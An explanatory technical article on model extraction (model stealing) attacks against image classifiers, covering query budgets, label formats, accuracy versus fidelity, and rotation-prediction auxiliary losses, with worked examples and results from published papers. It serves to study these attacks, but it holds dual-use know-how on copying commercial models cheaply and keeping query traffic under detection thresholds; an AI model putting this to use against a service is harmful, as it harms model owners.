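# Model extraction attacks that use self-supervised auxiliary objectives

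## How a classifier is copied through its answers

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack in which someone builds a working copy of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and training a second model on the answers. It threatens companies that sell a model's predictions but keep the model itself secret. The most common targets are image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which attacked image classifiers. Answers cost money and a stream of queries can attract attention, so attackers try to use fewer queries. One way is to give the copy a second training task whose correct answers come from the images themselves, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated from upright.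 Such a task is called self-supervised, and it is an auxiliary objective because the attacker needs only what the copy learns from it, not its output.

The attack became a practical concern once companies began to sell access to models' predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then copied them through the public query interface. One was a logistic regression, a simple model with few parameters, that recognised handwritten digits. They solved equations for its parameters, and after 650 queries their copy agreed with it on every input they tested. Solving for the parameters is very hard with deep networks, so attackers usually train a copy instead.

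### One attack from start to finish

The victim is the model under attack, which the attacker can query but cannot look inside. The copy is the network that the attacker trains to imitate the victim, also called a substitute, surrogate, extracted or clone model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack small enough to follow in full. The victim was trained on the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and correctly classified 95.75% of the test images.

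The attacker first collects a pool of unlabelled images. In this experiment, the pool was the same 50,000 photographs without their labels. This is a generous assumption, whereas *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that attackers can rarely find realistic data.

The attacker then sends some of the images in the pool to the victim and records the outputs. The number of images sent is the query budget. It was 250, 1,000 or 4,000 here, so even the largest budget left 46,000 images unused.

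The attacker then trains the copy on the pairs of image and answer. Write $V(x)_k$ for the probability that the victim gives to class $k$ on image $x$, and $C(x)_k$ for the copy's probability. With $q$ queried images and $K$ classes, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V(x_i)_k \,\log C(x_i)_k$$

Suppose the victim gives one picture probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck, while the half-trained copy gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With natural logarithms, the loss on this picture is about 0.87. Training changes the copy's weights in small steps that lower the loss. The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the copy's probabilities exactly match the victim's.

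The plain attack produced a copy that was right on 53.35% of test images with 250 answers, 73.47% with 1,000, and 86.51% with 4,000, still nine points short of the victim. The last few points take many more queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a victim that returned only the top class. A copy trained from scratch reached 50.26% with 1,000 queries, 85.38% with 20,000, and 90.27% with 45,000, against a victim at 91.76%. A different network, pretrained on the public ImageNet photographs, reached 82.20% with only 1,000 queries. Pretraining clearly matters, though it may not explain the whole gap, because the two copies also differed in architecture.

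Results like these depend on what the attacker starts with. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's data (the victim's own kind of data, other images of the same sort of thing, unrelated images, or no real images), by whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture, and by how much each answer reveals. This gives 24 combinations, and they consider two attacks comparable only if both fall in the same one. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers. They add that papers often omit whether the copy started from pretrained weights.

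### What an answer contains

The victim in the example gave a probability for every class. Many services reveal less, and a few might reveal more. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five formats, which for the cat picture would look like this:

| Format | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 0.70 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.70, dog 0.25 |
| All scores | cat 0.70, dog 0.25, truck 0.05 |
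| Logits | cat 2.64, dog 1.61, truck 0.00 |

Logits are the raw numbers the network computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. An answer that gives class probabilities is a soft label, and one that gives only the top class is a hard label.

To train on a hard label, the attacker puts 1 for the named class and 0 for the rest into the same formula. The loss on the cat picture is then $-\log 0.50$, about 0.69. This loss does not depend on how the copy divides the other half of its probability between dog and truck, so the attacker loses the information that this cat looks somewhat like a dog.

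The value of that information was clear before anyone used it for theft. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) compressed large networks into small ones by training the small network on the large one's probabilities, a method they named distillation. Their example is a picture of a BMW, which a good model will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but still far more often than for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number, the network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3"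 that the larger network gave to images of other digits.

When a model is very confident, the probabilities close to zero barely affect the loss. To address this, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax, which evens out the probabilities. An attacker cannot change the victim's temperature, but can get the same effect by raising each returned probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At $T = 2$, the cat picture's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. Jagielski and colleagues used $T = 1.5$ in their largest attack. In this sense, extraction with soft labels is distillation without permission, although someone who distils a model usually owns it and has its training data.

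Richer answers help the attacker. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that every paper that compared probabilities with labels got a better copy from probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries without confidence values, but that figure comes from attacks that solve equations and should not be applied to trained copies. The attacker does not need every score. Against a victim with 1,000 ImageNet classes, Jagielski and colleagues got no worse a copy from the five highest probabilities than from all 1,000. The true class was among the copy's five best guesses for 82.97% of images when they used five probabilities and 82.71% when they used all 1,000.

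### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can succeed in two ways, and Jagielski and colleagues gave each a definition. Accuracy is the probability that the copy's top class is the true one:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\arg\max_k C(x)_k = y\big]$$

Here $D_A$ is the distribution of images and true labels in the task that the victim performs. Fidelity replaces the true label with the victim's answer:

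$$\text{Fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[\arg\max_k C(x)_k = \arg\max_k V(x)_k\big]$$

The distribution $D_F$ may cover the same kind of image or something else that interests the attacker, such as deliberately distorted pictures. The general definition allows any measure of similarity between the two outputs, but the experiments use agreement on the top class. In practice, both quantities are shares of a held-out test set. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, point out that fidelity needs no true labels, so an attacker can measure it on any images, though this takes more queries. A stricter goal than high fidelity is a copy that agrees with the victim on every possible input, which attackers pursue by computing the weights directly.

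Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on the attacker's motive. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) separates theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, and gains nothing by reproducing the victim's mistakes, so accuracy matters. An attacker doing reconnaissance uses the copy to prepare a further attack, such as finding slightly altered images that fool the copy and then the victim, or working out whether a given record was in the victim's training data. For those purposes the copy must reproduce the victim's mistakes too, so fidelity matters.

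Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If a victim and its copy each classify 90 of 100 images correctly but err on different images, they agree only on the 80 that both get right, so fidelity is 80%. If they err on the same ten images but choose different wrong classes, fidelity is 90%. It reaches 100% only if they err on the same images and choose the same wrong classes. In general, if the victim's accuracy is $a$ and the copy's is $b$, fidelity must lie between $a + b - 1$ and $1 - |a - b|$. Two very accurate models therefore agree on most images whether or not one imitates the other, so high fidelity is weak evidence that the copy has learned the victim's peculiarities.

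Real copies seem to pick up few of the victim's mistakes. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one victim classified 93.61% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After 45,000 queries, its copy matched 98.44% of the victim's correct answers but only 21.13% of the wrong ones, or about 135 of some 640 mistakes. The copy, which had started from pretrained weights, classified 96.67% of the images correctly, three points more than the victim. Its fidelity was 93.50%. Such a copy would suit someone who wants an accurate model better than someone planning a further attack.

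### Paying for fewer labels

An attacker needs one query for each answer and has to limit the number of queries, partly because they cost money, though the sums in the literature are small. Tramèr and colleagues found a minimum price at Google of 50 US cents per 1,000 queries, at which the 4,000 answers in the CIFAR-10 attack would have cost two dollars. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, gives the cost of Knockoff Nets, a well-known attack, as about 30 dollars. These are old prices for modest models, but they suggest that cost alone would seldom stop an attacker.

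Query limits and monitoring probably matter more. A service may cap the number of queries per day, so an attack that needs 3,000 queries takes three days if the cap is 1,000. Operators also watch for unusual traffic, and Jagielski and Papernot cite the risk of detection, along with cost, as a reason to request as few labels as possible.

Unlabelled images, by contrast, are often plentiful. An attacker usually wants a classifier because they already have many images to classify, and these can serve as the pool for the attack. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions this assumption, linking a lack of prior knowledge about the victim's data to higher collection costs and a larger query budget. When the pool is large and the query budget is small, several machine learning methods can make better use of the few labels available.

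Active learning chooses which images to send. A common rule is to query the images on which the copy is least certain, retrain, and choose again. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write the general problem as

$$Q^{*} = \arg\max_{Q \subset X,\; |Q| \le B} I(Q; V)$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $B$ the query budget and $I(Q;V)$ the information about the victim that the query set $Q$ yields. The images left out of $Q$ play no further part in training.

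Semi-supervised learning trains the copy on both the answered images and the rest of the pool. For example, the copy can guess labels for the unanswered images and then learn from those guesses, which are called pseudo-labels. Jagielski and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that combines guessed labels with altered versions of the images. With 250 queries, the copy reached 87.98%, against 53.35% for the plain attack. It also beat a plain attack that used 4,000 queries, so the unlabelled images had replaced more than nine-tenths of the answers.

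Self-supervised learning also uses the images the victim has not labeled, but it trains the copy on a different task. For example, the attacker can rotate an image by 90 degrees and train the copy to detect the rotation. The correct answer is certain because the attacker rotated the image, whereas a pseudo-label is a guess at the victim's class and may be wrong. The attacker has no use for the angle itself, so the task helps only if features that reveal the angle also help to tell a cat from a truck.

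The categories overlap, and papers use the names loosely. An attacker can choose queries actively and still train on the data left unqueried. Adding a self-supervised loss to ordinary training on a few labels is a form of semi-supervised learning. Jagielski and colleagues class their rotation loss this way, but the survey *Attackers Can Do Better* puts the same paper under self-supervised learning. The approach is uncommon under either name. Of the 44 attacks on image classifiers that the survey covers, it lists three that use this approach to save queries, and it names active learning as the most common technique.

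When the attacker trains on both tasks at once, the loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}}(Q) + \lambda\, L_{\text{self}}(U)$$

The first part is the cross-entropy on the queried images $Q$. The second is the error on the self-supervised task over the unlabelled images $U$, weighted by $\lambda$. Only the first part requires the victim's answers. With a budget of 250 queries and the CIFAR-10 pool, the second could use 49,750 photographs that the victim never received. Both parts adjust the same inner layers of the copy, so what those layers learn about shapes and textures from the unqueried photographs can help the copy fit the 250 answers.

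## Rotation prediction as a second training task

Jagielski and colleagues trained their copy of the victim model on a rotation task that comes from research on training classifiers with few labels. Most of the evidence about the task also comes from that research, which uses true labels, whereas an attacker has only the victim model's outputs.

### One encoder and two heads

The copy consists of an encoder and two heads. The encoder $E$ is everything up to the second-to-last layer, and it turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $E(x)$. Each head is one linear layer followed by a softmax:

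$$C(x) = \text{softmax}(W_C E(x) + b_C), \qquad R(x) = \text{softmax}(W_R E(x) + b_R)$$

The class head outputs $C(x)$, a probability for each of the victim's classes, and the rotation head outputs $R(x)$, a probability for each of the four angles. The attacker can discard the rotation head after training, so the finished copy is no larger or slower than one trained without it.

Each image goes through the network four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Write $x^r$ for image $x$ turned by $90r$ degrees, with $r$ from 0 to 3. For $N$ images, the rotation loss is the average cross-entropy over all $4N$ pictures:

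$$L_{\text{rot}} = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=0}^{3}\log R(x_i^{r})_r$$

The loss is $\log 4$, about 1.39, at chance level, when the head gives each of the four angles a probability of 0.25, and it falls to zero when the head always gives the correct angle a probability of 1.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) introduced the task and its use of quarter turns. A computer can make a quarter turn by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves every pixel value intact. Other changes, such as rescaling, leave faint traces that a network can learn to detect without using the image's content. Gidaris and colleagues also tried other sets of angles on CIFAR-10. A classifier built on features from the four-angle task classified 89.06% of test images correctly. Eight angles gave 88.51%, upright and upside down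 alone gave 87.46%, and the two sideways turns alone gave 85.52%, probably because the images used to learn those features were never upright.

The full loss is the weighted sum from the previous section, $L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda L_{\text{rot}}$. Both terms update the encoder. The loss on the victim's answers also updates the class head, and the rotation loss also updates the rotation head. An image that the attacker never sent to the victim therefore has no direct effect on the class head.

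*S4L* (Zhai, Oliver and colleagues, 2019), from which Jagielski and colleagues took their loss, used equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images in each small training batch. An attacker who did the same with 250 images the target model has labelled and 49,750 it has not would reuse each labelled image about 199 times in one pass through the unlabelled ones. This reuse needs no further queries, because the attacker has stored the model's answers.

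### One training step

Take a step with one answered image, one image from the rest of the pool, three classes and $\lambda = 1$. The victim gave the answered image probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the copy currently gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The loss on the answer is

$$-(0.80\log 0.60 + 0.15\log 0.30 + 0.05\log 0.10) \approx 0.70$$

The attacker turns the other image four ways. Suppose the rotation head gives the correct angle probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The rotation loss is

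$$-\tfrac{1}{4}(\log 0.7 + \log 0.6 + \log 0.8 + \log 0.5) \approx 0.45$$

The total loss is 1.15, but the training step depends on how the loss changes with each head's raw outputs. For a softmax with cross-entropy, this derivative is the predicted probability minus the target. At the class head, the derivatives are −0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, so the step raises the first raw output and lowers the other two. At the rotation head, the derivative for the correct angle is its probability minus 1, divided by four because the loss is averaged over four pictures. This gives −0.075, −0.100, −0.050 and −0.125. The last picture has the most influence because the head gave its correct angle the lowest probability.

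Backpropagation carries both sets of derivatives into the encoder, where they add up. If both would move a weight in the same direction, it moves further. If they conflict, they partly cancel. $\lambda$ sets how much the rotation task counts. Zhai and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best, though not by much. Tran (2019), in *Exploring Self-Supervised Regularization for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, also settled on 1 for every dataset and network he tried. This helps an attacker, who would need extra answers from the victim to compare values of $\lambda$.

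### From pretraining to joint training

Gidaris and colleagues trained on the two tasks one after the other. They first trained a network on rotations alone, using all the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, then kept its first two blocks of layers fixed and trained a new third block on the true labels. This network classified 91.16% of test images correctly, compared with 92.80% for the same architecture trained entirely with labels. When the two fixed blocks held random weights instead, accuracy was 72.50%. With fewer than 1,000 labelled images per class, using the rotation features gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, and the gap widened as the number of labels fell.

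However, the most useful features were in the middle of the network. In a four-block network, a classifier on the output of the second block reached 89.06% accuracy, but one on the last block reached only 61.73%. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the later layers become too specialised in predicting rotation.

S4L (self-supervised semi-supervised learning) trains on rotations and labels together. Zhai and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, keeping the labels of either 10% of the images (about 128 per class) or 1% (about 13 per class). The table gives the share of images whose true class was among the network's five best guesses.

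| Training method | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 80.43% | 48.43% |
| Rotation first, then labels | 78.53% | 45.11% |
| Pseudo-labels | 82.41% | 51.56% |
| S4L, rotation and labels together | 83.82% | 53.37% |

The labels-only baseline is strong because Zhai and colleagues tuned it by training several thousand models. Joint training still beat it by 3.4 points with 10% of the labels and 4.9 points with 1%. Training on rotation first and then fine-tuning all the layers on the labels did slightly worse than the baseline. A plausible reason for the difference is that joint training applies the label loss from the start, which keeps the last layers from specialising in rotation.

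A later repetition gives some reassurance about the size of the gain. Xu, Liu and Gong (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning via Conditional Rotation Angle Estimation*, ran S4L with different image preprocessing. Adding the rotation loss to their labels-only network raised accuracy from 83.07% to 86.28%, and from 69.07% to 74.16% with 1% of the labels. These gains of 3.2 and 5.1 points are almost the same as before. However, the labels-only accuracy with 1% of the labels was 69%, up from 48% in the earlier experiment, which is a lot for preprocessing to explain.

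The rotation loss also works alongside other ways of using unlabelled images. Zhai and colleagues combined it with one loss that keeps predictions stable under small changes to the image and another that rewards confident predictions. With 10% of the labels and a wider network, this reached 88.80% accuracy. Retraining on pseudo-labels and then on the true labels raised accuracy to 91.23%, compared with 92.82% for the original network trained on all the labels.

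### Why orientation can teach classes

To detect that a photograph of a dog is upside down, a network must locate the dog and must have learned which way up dogs usually are. Gidaris and colleagues argue that it cannot do this well without learning to recognise objects and their parts. They found that the network's activity was strongest on eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as in a network trained with labels. As the network got better at predicting rotation during training, classifiers built on its features also improved. But that correlation comes from a single training run, and Tran cites earlier work in which better performance on the self-supervised task did not always come with better performance on the task of interest.

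If this account is right, rotation should teach more about shape than about texture, because turning a picture leaves its textures unchanged. Yamaguchi, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Image Enhanced Rotation Prediction for Self-Supervised Learning*, found this limitation and tried to fix it. They also solarised the images (inverting the brighter pixels) by varying amounts and trained the network to predict the amount as well as the angle. The accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting features rose from 43.0% to 49.0% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. When they solarised the images but trained the network to predict only the angle, accuracy was 43.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from predicting the solarisation.

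Xu and colleagues saw something similar with rotation. When they added rotated images to 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images without a rotation-prediction task, the error rate was 62.73%, worse than the 56.76% from labels alone.

The rotation loss may also reduce overfitting. A large network can fit 250 answers by relying on accidents, such as the background colour of a few pictures. A second task makes this harder because the network must use the same features for both tasks. Tran tested whether this works without any extra images. He trained on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used the same images for a self-supervised task based on rotations and flips. The error rate was 29.44%, against 46.43% for ordinary training. Adding unlabelled images to the self-supervised task reduced it to 17.88%. More than half of the improvement came without unlabelled data, though the 46.43% is from someone else's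 experiment and a better-tuned baseline would narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues got 36.09% with the same number of labels and a different network.

### Images and networks it does not suit

The task depends on photographs having a usual way up. Gidaris and colleagues note that pictures showing only round objects are an exception, and satellite photographs and microscope slides have the same problem. If a picture looks identical at all four angles, the loss on it cannot fall below $\log 4$, about 1.39, and training on it does not improve the network's features. If it looks the same after half a turn, the loss cannot fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69.

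Rotation is hard to predict for some digits, because a 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. In S4L, Zhai and colleagues also trained the class head on rotated versions of labelled images, keeping the original label, which added almost one point on ImageNet. An attacker who did this with digits would train the copy to label the same shape as both 6 and 9.

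Tran got weak results on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, but he suspects a different cause. The digit to recognise is in the centre, often with other digits beside it, and he speculates that the network works out the rotation from those neighbours. With 250 labels, his error rate was 8.32%, against 4.35% for Mean Teacher, which trains a network to agree with a running average of its own past versions. With all 73,257 labels, Tran's method was slightly ahead, at 2.26% against 2.50%. His explanation would account for the weak results appearing only when labels are few, as they are for an attacker.

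Small encoders seem to benefit less, at least on hard tasks. In the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the rotation loss clearly helped a 200-layer copy but did little for a 50-layer one. Zhai and colleagues also did better with a larger S4L network, reaching 86.41% with 10% of the labels and 57.50% with 1%. Making the labels-only network four times wider had added less than one point with 10% of the labels. However, they also used more compute to tune the larger S4L network, so its size may not explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues got large gains from rotation with a network of only about 1.5 million parameters. Whether an encoder is too small may therefore depend on the number and difficulty of the classes.

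Rotation prediction also requires more computation, because processing each image in four rotations turns a pool of 50,000 images into 200,000 in each pass. An attacker could rotate each image by one random angle instead, but Gidaris and colleagues found that processing all four versions together worked significantly better.

### Flips, colour and a rotation head for each class

Tran's method, SESEMI, adds a left-right flip and an up-down flip to the four rotations, so the second head chooses among six options. He reports an 8.2% improvement over rotations alone on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. This is a little surprising because a mirrored photograph usually looks as natural as the original. In the same experiment, recognising rotations or flips helped more than filling in a missing square or restoring the colours of a grey picture. Tran suggests that a self-supervised classification task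 fits better with a main task that is also classification.

*Color-S4L* (Chen, 2024) turned colour into a classification task. A separate network recolours some images, and the main network learns to recognise them as a seventh class alongside SESEMI's six. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, the error rate was 20.45% with colour and 18.45% when Chen ran SESEMI without it. On SVHN with 250 labels, colour helped one network architecture and hurt another. Any gain seems too unreliable to justify training a second network.

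Xu and colleagues made a more fundamental change with conditional rotation angle estimation, or CRAE. They gave each class its own rotation head, $R_k$, and weighted the heads by the predicted class probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{angle } r \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C(x)_k \, R_k(x)_r$$

Suppose an unlabelled picture shows a cat, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. The cat head gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9, and the dog head gives it 0.4. The combined probability is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70$. Changing the class probabilities to 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog would raise the combined probability to 0.75 and lower the rotation loss. Training therefore pushes the class prediction towards "cat" without a label. In S4L, by contrast, unlabelled images never adjust the class head.

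This only works if the cat head is better than the dog head at turning cats upright, which is not true at the start. The labelled images start the specialisation, and better class predictions then help each head specialise in its own class. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the same small network with true labels. The table gives the error rates, including those for MixMatch, the guessed-label method that Jagielski and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 attack.

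| Method | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 250 labels | SVHN, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 56.76% | 19.65% | 23.27% | 7.26% |
| Rotation first, then labels | 53.66% | 17.39% | 16.21% | 5.61% |
| S4L | 32.66% | 15.71% | 10.48% | 5.74% |
| CRAE | 17.07% | 9.07% | 9.23% | 4.74% |
| CRAE+ | 10.76% | 5.98% | 4.10% | 3.36% |
| MixMatch | 11.08% | 6.24% | 3.78% | 2.89% |

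With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, CRAE roughly halved the error of S4L. Having several rotation heads accounts for about 9 of the 16 points between them, and the link between class and angle accounts for about 6. When Xu and colleagues kept the ten heads but stopped the rotation loss from adjusting the class prediction, the error was 23.27%, almost the same as the 23.26% from ten independently trained rotation heads.

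CRAE+ also trains the network towards a sharpened average of its class predictions for the four rotated versions of each image, and it blends a second image into each one before passing it to the rotation heads. The sharpened average is a kind of pseudo-label, so CRAE+ catches up with MixMatch partly by using a technique from the same family. S4L's plain rotation loss does much worse than MixMatch in every column, which suggests that an attacker with small images and few answers from the target model would do better to start with pseudo-labels.

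An attacker could not repeat these experiments with only the 250 labels reported, because Xu and colleagues also set aside a validation set of 5,000 images, and an attacker would have to spend a query to label each one. A smaller validation set may be enough. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, Zhai and colleagues found that they would select the same best model using 1,000 validation images, one per class, as using about 50,000.

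### Rotation beside newer methods

Rotation prediction has fallen far behind newer methods for training an encoder without labels. A common test freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features. On ImageNet, Yamaguchi and colleagues got 42.2% accuracy with rotation features and 76.0% with features from an encoder trained on labels. *A Review on Discriminative Self-supervised Learning Methods in Computer Vision* (2024) lists 74.1% for a newer method, Self-Classifier, and 76.5% for training with labels.

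The gap is smaller when some labels are available during training. *Semi-supervised Contrastive Learning with Similarity Co-calibration* (2021) compares S4L with BYOL, which trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. With 10% of the ImageNet labels, the true class was in the top five predictions for 89.0% of images with BYOL and 83.8% with S4L. With 1%, BYOL reached 78.4%, while the original S4L result was 53.37%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports 80.1% with 1% of the labels for FlexMatch, a pseudo-label method, here started from self-supervised weights. These comparisons may understate S4L's accuracy, since Xu and colleagues reached 74.16% with it. BYOL also trained for 1,000 passes, compared with 200 for S4L with 10% of the labels.

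Rotation prediction can still improve the methods that overtook it when added to them. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (Addepalli, Bhogale and colleagues, 2022) added a rotation loss to BYOL and to SimCLR, a contrastive method that also pushes the features of different images apart. With the same number of training passes, accuracy rose from 63.64% to 68.62% for BYOL on 100 ImageNet classes, and from 88.77% to 90.91% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

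Addepalli and colleagues argue that the newer methods learn slowly because some of their training signals are wrong. SimCLR pushes apart the representations of different images even when both show cats, and BYOL may pull together two crops of one photograph that show different things. Rotation prediction avoids this problem because its labels, the rotation angles, are always correct. To test their explanation, they used true labels to stop SimCLR from pushing apart images of the same class, and the benefit of adding rotation shrank from 2.14 points to 0.88. Their version also takes less compute than S4L's because it rotates each augmented image by a single random angle. They say it adds no compute to backpropagation, which is hard to accept, since the rotated images need a backward pass too.

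## What the rotation loss achieved in extraction experiments

Jagielski and colleagues turned the rotation loss into an extraction attack by using the training method of Zhai and colleagues with the victim model's outputs in place of the true labels. They tried this only on ImageNet. For experiments with smaller images and fewer queries, they used MixMatch, which has no rotation task. Those experiments produced the paper's largest reductions in queries.

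### A victim trained on a billion photographs

The victim was a classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on 1 billion Instagram images. It had 84.2% top-1 and 97.2% top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet test images, which was state of the art at the time.

The attacker had no access to the Instagram images but had the roughly 1.3 million photographs in the public ImageNet training set, whose labels they ignored. They sent 10% of these photographs to the victim, about 130,000 or 130 per class, and received a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. They used the other 1.1 million or so only for the rotation loss. The copy was a ResNet-v2, a standard image network, with either 50 or 200 layers.

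The attack counted as a success if the copy outperformed the same network trained on the same photographs with ImageNet's own labels, even if it did not match the victim. This is a sensible test of whether the copy gained some of the benefit of the billion private images through the victim's answers, but a weak test of whether it could replace the victim.

The table gives top-5 accuracy, then top-5 fidelity. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the copy's five highest-ranked classes. Top-5 fidelity is presumably the same measure with the victim's top class in place of the true one.

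| Labels for training | 50 layers | 50 layers, rotation | 200 layers | 200 layers, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own, 10% of images | 81.86 / 82.95 | 82.27 / 84.14 | 83.50 / 84.96 | 85.10 / 86.29 |
| Victim's, 10% of images | 82.71 / 84.18 | 82.76 / 84.73 | 84.81 / 86.36 | 86.17 / 88.16 |
| Victim's five highest scores, 10% of images | 82.97 / 84.52 | 82.84 / 84.59 | 85.00 / 86.67 | 86.11 / 87.54 |
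| ImageNet's own, all images | 92.45 / 93.93 | not run | 93.70 / 95.11 | not run |
| Victim's, all images | 93.00 / 94.64 | not run | 94.26 / 96.24 | not run |
| Victim's five highest scores, all images | 93.12 / 94.87 | not run | 94.21 / 95.85 | not run |

The attack met its own criterion for success in every column, because both versions of the victim's answers gave a more accurate copy than ImageNet's labels did. Jagielski and colleagues left out the rotation loss when the attacker queried every image, because no unlabelled images remained. They could still have computed it on the labelled images. Tran's CIFAR-10 experiment suggests this might have helped a little, since rotations and flips of the labelled images alone reduced the error there.

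### Separating the victim's contribution from rotation's

The best copy differs from the plain baseline in two ways, its labels and its rotation loss. The table below shows the effect of each separately, in points of accuracy. It also includes top-1 accuracy, which counts only the copy's first guess.

| Change | 50 layers, top-5 | 200 layers, top-5 | 50 layers, top-1 | 200 layers, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
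| Victim's answers instead of ImageNet's labels, no rotation | +0.85 | +1.31 | +1.02 | +1.88 |
| Adding rotation to ImageNet's labels | +0.41 | +1.60 | +0.51 | +1.35 |
| Adding rotation to the victim's answers | +0.05 | +1.36 | +0.36 | +1.42 |
| Adding rotation to the victim's five highest scores | −0.13 | +1.11 | −0.59 | +0.49 |
| Both changes, with all of the victim's scores | +0.90 | +2.67 | +1.38 | +3.30 |

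For the 200-layer network, learning rotations and training on the victim's answers improved accuracy by about the same amount, and the combined gain was nearly the sum of the two. Top-1 accuracy was 61.2% with ImageNet's labels alone, 62.5% with the labels and rotations, and 64.5% with rotations and the victim's answers in place of the labels.

The rotation loss helped about as much when the network trained on ImageNet's labels as when it trained on the victim's answers. The benefit therefore does not depend on the victim, and anyone training a 200-layer classifier on a tenth of ImageNet's labels could have had it. When both networks used rotation, the attacker gained 1.07 points of top-5 accuracy by training on the victim's answers instead of ImageNet's labels.

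Fidelity also rose, even though the unqueried photographs contain no information about the victim. The victim is usually right, so a copy that classifies more images correctly will agree with it more often. In the 200-layer copy, the rotation loss raised top-1 fidelity by 1.82 points, from 66.40% to 68.22%, and the 1.42-point gain in accuracy could account for most of that increase.

Subtracting accuracy from fidelity gives a lower bound on the share of images on which the copy repeats the victim's mistakes. This bound rose from 3.35% to 3.75% when the rotation loss was added to training on the victim's answers, and fell from 2.64% to 2.52% when it was added to training on ImageNet's labels. These results give little evidence that the rotation loss helps a copy learn the victim's errors, which occur on 15.8% of images.

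Jagielski and colleagues ran each of their CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments five times, but they report a single figure, with no spread, for each ImageNet setting. If they tested on the usual 50,000 validation images, the choice of test images alone gives each top-5 figure a standard error of about 0.16 points. Variation between training runs would add an unknown amount. The gain for the 200-layer network is probably real, because it appears with all three kinds of label, and a separate model was trained on each. The 50-layer network gained only 0.05 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

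When the attacker saw only the victim's five highest probabilities, accuracy barely fell without rotation, but with rotation the 200-layer copy's top-1 accuracy fell from 64.47% to 63.28%, which removed about two-thirds of the gain from rotation. There is no obvious reason why a loss that does not use the victim's outputs should work less well when the victim returns fewer probabilities. Top-5 accuracy barely changed, so the drop may just be variation between runs. The experiment also did not test a victim that returned only its top class, so it does not show how well rotation would work against a service that gives hard labels.

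### How much the gain is worth

With the victim's answers for 10% of the images, the best copy reached 86.17% top-5 accuracy, about 8 points below what the same network achieved when the attacker queried every image (94.26%). Its top-1 accuracy was 64.47%, 14 points below the fully queried network's 78.57% and nearly 20 points below the victim's. Jagielski and colleagues compare the gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points from the victim's answers with the whole field's progress on ImageNet, where the best top-1 result had been improving by about one point a year. This comparison makes the attack look better than it should, because a point is much easier to gain at 61% accuracy than at the level of the best models.

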